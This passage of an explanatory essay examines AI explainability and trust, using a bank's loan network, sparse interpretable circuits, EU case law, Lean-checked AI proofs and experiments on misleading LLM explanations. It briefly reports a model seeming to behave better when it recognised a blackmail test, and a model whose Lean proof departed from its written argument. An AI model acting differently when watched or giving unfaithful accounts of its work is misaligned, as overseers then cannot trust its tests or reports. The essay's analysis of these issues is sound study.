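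Other rival explanations conflict, but new evidence can distinguish them. If nearly everyone in the bank's files with a certain postcode also has a low income, a unit in the network might track either one. The engineer can submit an application with that postcode and a high income and see whether the unit responds. She can also intervene on the unit and check whether the rest of the network behaves as it should under each interpretation. If two explanations make different predictions for at least one possible input or intervention, some experiment can in principle tell them apart, though she may not think of it.

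The remaining explanations agree on every test the engineer can run, and Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. If an explanation only has to help people predict and change what the network does, several can be acceptable at once. If understanding requires a single correct explanation, researchers will need stricter criteria than their methods now use. The first position seems reasonable for most purposes here, because applicants aren't affected by differences between explanations that make the same predictions. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the network "really" represents age, because two equally good explanations might differ on that.

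The experiments also used tiny networks that each computed a very simple function. A large network has more parts, which allows more rival explanations, but it also has to handle far more varied inputs, which could rule out many of those explanations. It is hard to predict which effect is stronger.

Retraining can also change the explanation for a decision. According to a review that Yampolskiy quotes, equally accurate models can reach the same predictions through different internal processes, so explanations can change from one model to the next. If the bank retrains its network and the new version refuses the same applicant for a different reason, neither explanation was wrong, because they describe different models.

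For the applicant, the main problem with rival explanations is that the bank chooses which one she hears. She might have got the loan with 4,000 euros less debt, or with the same debt and no missed payments, or after two more years in her job. All three can be true. The bank could give her the one that sounds most respectable, or one she can do nothing about, without telling her anything false. A rule about which counterfactuals a bank must disclose could prevent this, but better interpretability wouldn't.

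### Building the model to be explained

All these arguments assume the model is fixed. The bank could instead train one whose workings are easier to follow. Rao recommends this too, and suggests that developers avoid unnecessarily complex behaviour in their models.

OpenAI tested the idea on language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025). In an ordinary network, nearly every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to be zero during training, so each unit had only a few connections. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then tested the models on simple tasks in computer code and, for each task, removed every part the model didn't need. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar training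 loss.

One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. In the circuit for this task, one unit detects a quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. A person can follow the whole algorithm, and the researchers could test it by removing the circuit's connections.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger sparse models improve both, but they need on the order of 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. The models in the study were also far smaller and weaker than commercial systems, and the researchers didn't yet know how to make much larger ones while keeping them interpretable. A bank that scores loans with a small network might accept these drawbacks, but a company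 that trains the largest language models almost certainly wouldn't unless the method came to need much less computing.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that this trade can't be avoided. If readable rules could fully describe a language model, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of hand-written program that dominated AI in the 1980s. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules exist and that the model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones rules can't capture.

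But the failure of expert systems shows only that people couldn't write good enough rules by interviewing experts. They might still be able to extract such rules from a network that has already learned the task. Even if no complete set of rules exists, some valuable abilities may still be explainable. For example, closing quotations correctly is a small ability, but it is useful to programmers, and the circuit for it is simple. Researchers don't yet know whether more impressive abilities also have simple circuits, and Cheng assumes that they don't.

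### What the law asks for

Rao applies the complexity results to regulation and concludes that no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error, so some rules implicitly require the impossible. Rao claims in the proof that the unavoidable error becomes too large to neglect once a model is complex enough. However, the proof relies on a bound equal to the smallest difference between two outputs, which doesn't grow with the model's complexity. The debt rule with 10,000 hidden exceptions is a counterexample if error is measured as an average. The model is very complex, but a one-sentence explanation of it would be wrong for hardly anyone.

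The claim holds if "negligible" means no error on any possible input, and Rao is right that a law requiring "full explainability" in this sense would be unworkable. But it is unclear whether any law does. Rao's main European example, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, requires "sufficient transparency" for people to interpret a high-risk system's output, which is much less than full explainability. Rao writes only that this requirement may contradict the demand for accuracy.

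The EU Court of Justice addressed the matter more directly in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. EU data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court had to decide what that meant.

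The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Either might be completely faithful, but she couldn't use it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent changes in her personal data would have led to a different result.

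That is much closer to the 4,000-euro answer than to a stand-in for the whole model, so neither Rao's theorem nor the inequality between log-loss and length rules it out. It also resembles Rao's recommendation that regulators set different explanation requirements for different purposes.

The explanation must still cover the principles the company actually applied, so an unfaithful letter that cited the applicant's credit history instead of her postcode would fall short. She couldn't tell from the letter that it was unfaithful. Under the judgment, a company that claims its method is a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. An authority with access to the model could also rerun her application with a different postcode.

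## Whether failed explanation leaves only trust

A data protection authority can rerun a loan application with a different postcode and catch a false explanation without understanding the bank's network. Truong and colleagues don't consider such checks on individual outputs. They write that when explanation fails, users have to choose between rejecting a valuable output and accepting it because they trust the system's competence. They expect explanation to keep failing, so they conclude that trust may be permanently necessary for anyone who wants to use complex AI systems.

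They consider trust an inferior substitute. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic system can act on its diagnosis, but she can't connect it to the rest of what she knows, so she can't adapt the reasoning to an unusual patient or teach it to a student. In their model, the beliefs she accepts on trust form separate pieces of her knowledge network.

Truong and colleagues also see an advantage in this, which they call the option value of trust. Someone who accepts only what fits their existing beliefs will have coherent beliefs but may never get beyond them. A belief taken on trust can also help with later explanations. If the doctor accepts that a certain pattern in a scan matters, she and the engineer have one more concept in common.

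The philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 article *Epistemic Dependence* discusses trust in another's competence. Such dependence is ordinary. A patient relies on a doctor, who relies on a laboratory, which relies on the manufacturer of its instruments, and nobody in the chain could check all of it. So the need to trust an AI system isn't alarming in itself. The more important questions are what evidence people have that the system deserves their trust, and whether they have an alternative to trusting it.

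### What a track record can support

Truong and colleagues recommend that AI systems earn trust as calculators did, through a consistent record of correct results. Independent testers would establish this record separately for each domain, which might favour specialised systems over general ones. Philosophers call the underlying idea reliabilism, or computational reliabilism when it concerns computer programs. On this view, a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't understand the process.

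A record of success supports only a limited claim. If a system makes no errors in n independent test cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 correct answers, it could still be wrong once in 333 cases. Ruling out an error rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million correct answers without an error. These limits apply only to cases like those in the test.

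Calculators are a misleading example because people don't trust them on their record alone. Engineers know the procedure a calculator uses for addition, and it is the same for numbers nobody has added before. A neural network that was right about 10,000 salaried applicants might treat self-employed ones differently.

The bank can't compile a complete record. It can count how many of its borrowers failed to repay, but it can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway. Without such an experiment, the record is little help in judging whether refusing the applicant was a mistake, which is what she wants to know.

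Records also go out of date, for example when interest rates double or the bank replaces its network with a more capable one. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone who understands a system's limits can reasonably trust it with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it elsewhere. General-purpose language models make this hard, because people use them far beyond the tasks on which anyone has measured their reliability.

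More capable systems may also recognise when they are being tested and behave better because of it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done in the blackmail scenario. Good test results might therefore be partly due to the system recognising the test.

### Trust as checking less often

People can trust a system partially. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring and presents a mathematical model of users and developers who meet repeatedly. Developers can spend extra to make safe systems, or make unsafe ones and risk a penalty. Some users check every time, while others check until they have seen a run of good behaviour and only occasionally after that.

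Suppose a developer earns 10 each round someone uses its system, safety costs 3 and the penalty for an unsafe system is 1. If users never check, an unsafe system brings in 9 per round and a safe one 7. If users check every round and leave after the first bad result, the unsafe developer earns 9 once, which over 20 rounds averages 0.45 per round, compared with 7 for a safe developer. A user who checks the first five rounds and then one round in ten makes about 6.5 checks instead of 20, and still catches the unsafe developer in the first round.

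Bashir and colleagues find that safe systems become widely used only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and it is practical for users to check at least occasionally. Neither blind trust nor regulation alone produces this outcome. However, each developer in their game is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. A real developer could behave well until its users stopped checking, so later checks would matter much more than the model implies.

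### Checking an answer without understanding it

People can check some outputs without trusting the system that produced them. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it, without knowing how the program found them. An explanation would also show a method that the multiplication doesn't reveal. Since 8,051 is 90² − 7², it must equal (90 − 7)(90 + 7), and someone who sees this can use the same method on other numbers.

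Mathematicians now face this difference on a large scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems or groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT's Pro setting. Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

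Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type (a programmer's term for a kind of data) and a proof as a program that must produce something of that type. If the program passes Lean's checks, the statement follows from the axioms and definitions. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts why mathematicians wanted such tools. Tom Hales had proved a conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, and his proof ran to hundreds of pages and relied on extensive computer calculations. Referees spent years on it and still couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer.

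A checked proof still requires some trust, but in fewer and simpler things. Someone has to confirm that the code doesn't use extra axioms or Lean's "sorry" keyword, which stands in for a missing proof. The checker could have a bug, though people can run the proof through a second, independent checker. Someone also has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what mathematicians mean by the theorem. This is much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier release in which readers had to compare 12 statements instead of studying 249 pages.

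Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the 372 problems had Lean proofs at the time of the release. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the other results could contain errors. It soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). We would expect this if the checking works, but three cases are weak evidence. If Lean proofs made no difference and about two thirds of the manuscripts lacked them, there would still be about a 29% chance that all three withdrawn manuscripts would lack them.

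Readers can't use the model's track record to judge the unchecked results, because OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released no data about which ones it couldn't solve. Nobody outside the company can calculate how often the model produces a convincing proof that turns out to be wrong.

### What the proof checker leaves unexplained

A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of the claim, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 while the original expression gives 1. When the user asked for this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and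 Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

The same mismatch affects a much more important result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the 166-page paper with its Lean version. One bound in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker result. In another place, both the bound and the method behind it differ. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper's argument to be right, not that the argument is wrong.

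In the terms used for AI decisions, the paper may be an unfaithful explanation of a correct result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still expects the Lean code to contain a valid solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. An automatic translator may depart from the paper's proof in this way if it is judged only on whether Lean accepts the code, because replacing a faulty step then counts as much as translating a sound one.

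Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving all ambiguities is harder than problems that computers provably can't solve. Mathematicians can still check a particular translation, or ask an author what an ambiguous sentence means.

Even a faithful, fully checked proof may teach people very little. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians accept that the Navier–Stokes proof is probably correct, but James Maynard of Oxford describes how hard it is for people to learn anything from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. His remark suggests that part of the problem is bad writing, which mathematicians could fix with enough time.

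The October papers had similar problems. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a mathematician who tried to read one about a favourite problem found it unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Others were thrilled, including Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a human who proved the new result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would have won a Fields Medal at once.

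Many mathematicians objected to the companies' priorities as well as to the papers. After the September announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies were closing off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed the letter by early October. Terence Tao, another medallist, argued in a lecture on 9 October that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that pursuing it blindly now harms mathematics.

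These reactions support Truong and colleagues' claim that people lose something when they accept a result they can't follow, though the loss differs somewhat from what their model suggests. Mathematicians can't easily adapt the method to a different problem, but they can still use the theorem as a step in other proofs without knowing why it is true. For example, the Riemann result, if it holds, would give a quick way to compute certain square roots without relying on random choices.

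The checked proofs are also a counterexample to the claim that people must either trust an output or reject it. A mathematician can accept a theorem that Lean has verified without understanding the proof or trusting the model that wrote it. But this isn't possible when a company withholds the proof. In late October, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved part of another famous problem, on the foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before they released it. Until they release it, everyone else has to trust the claim or suspend judgement.

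Few AI decisions resemble theorems. Lean could check a proof that the bank's software followed a formally stated rule, such as never using a postcode, if someone managed to write one. But it couldn't verify that the applicant deserved to be refused, because nobody has formally defined what that means.

### Partial explanations and refusing to use the system

The applicant can still have part of the decision checked. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with 4,000 euros less debt, a regulator can submit the altered application and see whether the decision changes, so she doesn't have to take the bank's word for it. She still has to trust the bank, or ask someone to investigate, on anything the explanation leaves out, such as whether the network used her debt as a sign of her age.

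Truong and colleagues mention rejecting an output mainly as a way to lose something valuable. How much is lost depends on the alternative. Suppose 4% of borrowers default when the bank uses a simple score that anyone can read, and 3.8% when it uses the network. On 10,000 loans, the network prevents 20 defaults. The bank might reasonably decide that this isn't worth the complaints, audits and hidden errors that come with a system nobody can explain. The decision would be harder if the network halved the default rate.

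Declining is also sensible when a system works well but serves someone else's interests. Paaßen and colleagues imagine an insurer that uses an AI system to predict customers' illnesses and raises their premiums accordingly. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, customers have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer gains from overestimating their risk. Neither a track record nor a better explanation would remove that motive.

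However, the person affected often doesn't decide whether the network is used. The bank can decline to use it, but the applicant can only go to another bank, which may use a similar network. Whether she has an alternative to trust depends on regulators and competitors as much as on technology.

Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics urged researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI and called the October release a show of power, not of scholarship.

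### Whether fluent explanations mislead people

Truong and colleagues warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations. They worry that a model could win people's trust this way and that people would then ask for fewer genuine explanations. If so, people would also make less use of the alternatives to trust, since those who think they understand an answer have less reason to check it.

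Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people judge answers they can't check. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI system's answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation.

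| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and written reasoning persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer improve their judgement. Their figures are less clear. The full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged and raised acceptance of correct ones by nearly 15 points, so it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as the two-sided arguments did. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard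 error of a difference between two groups is roughly 7 points, and none of the differences in acceptance of wrong answers is clearly more than chance.

The participants' ratings are better evidence for the warning. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards, so the explanations could describe R1's actual process only by luck. Yet participants rated 83% of them as helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answers, compared with 56.5% for R1's own written reasoning, which may not be faithful either.

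Participants also judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Confusing reasoning was a useful warning, because most of the answers that came with it were wrong. If a model learned to write more smoothly without becoming more accurate, readers would lose that warning.

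Other experiments measured confidence directly. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) recounts research by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at recognising the wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study in which people made a decision alone, then saw an AI system's prediction, and then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without making them more accurate. The increase is small, and considering the same question a third time may also make people surer.

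The effect doesn't always appear. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared an explanation of the AI system's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, and no explanation, with about 200 participants. Average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.70 with the verdict explanation and 5.78 in the other two conditions, a difference well within chance. When the AI system's advice was wrong, people who saw an explanation of the verdict were, if anything, slightly less confident than people who saw none (5.59 against 5.70).

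Fluent explanations can make people surer of wrong answers, depending on the task and the kind of explanation. These experiments don't test Truong and colleagues' further prediction that people who get used to convincing explanations will stop demanding genuine ones. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks and record how often they asked for reasons or checked an answer.

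Explanations seem safer when they give people something to check. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation was visibly inconsistent.
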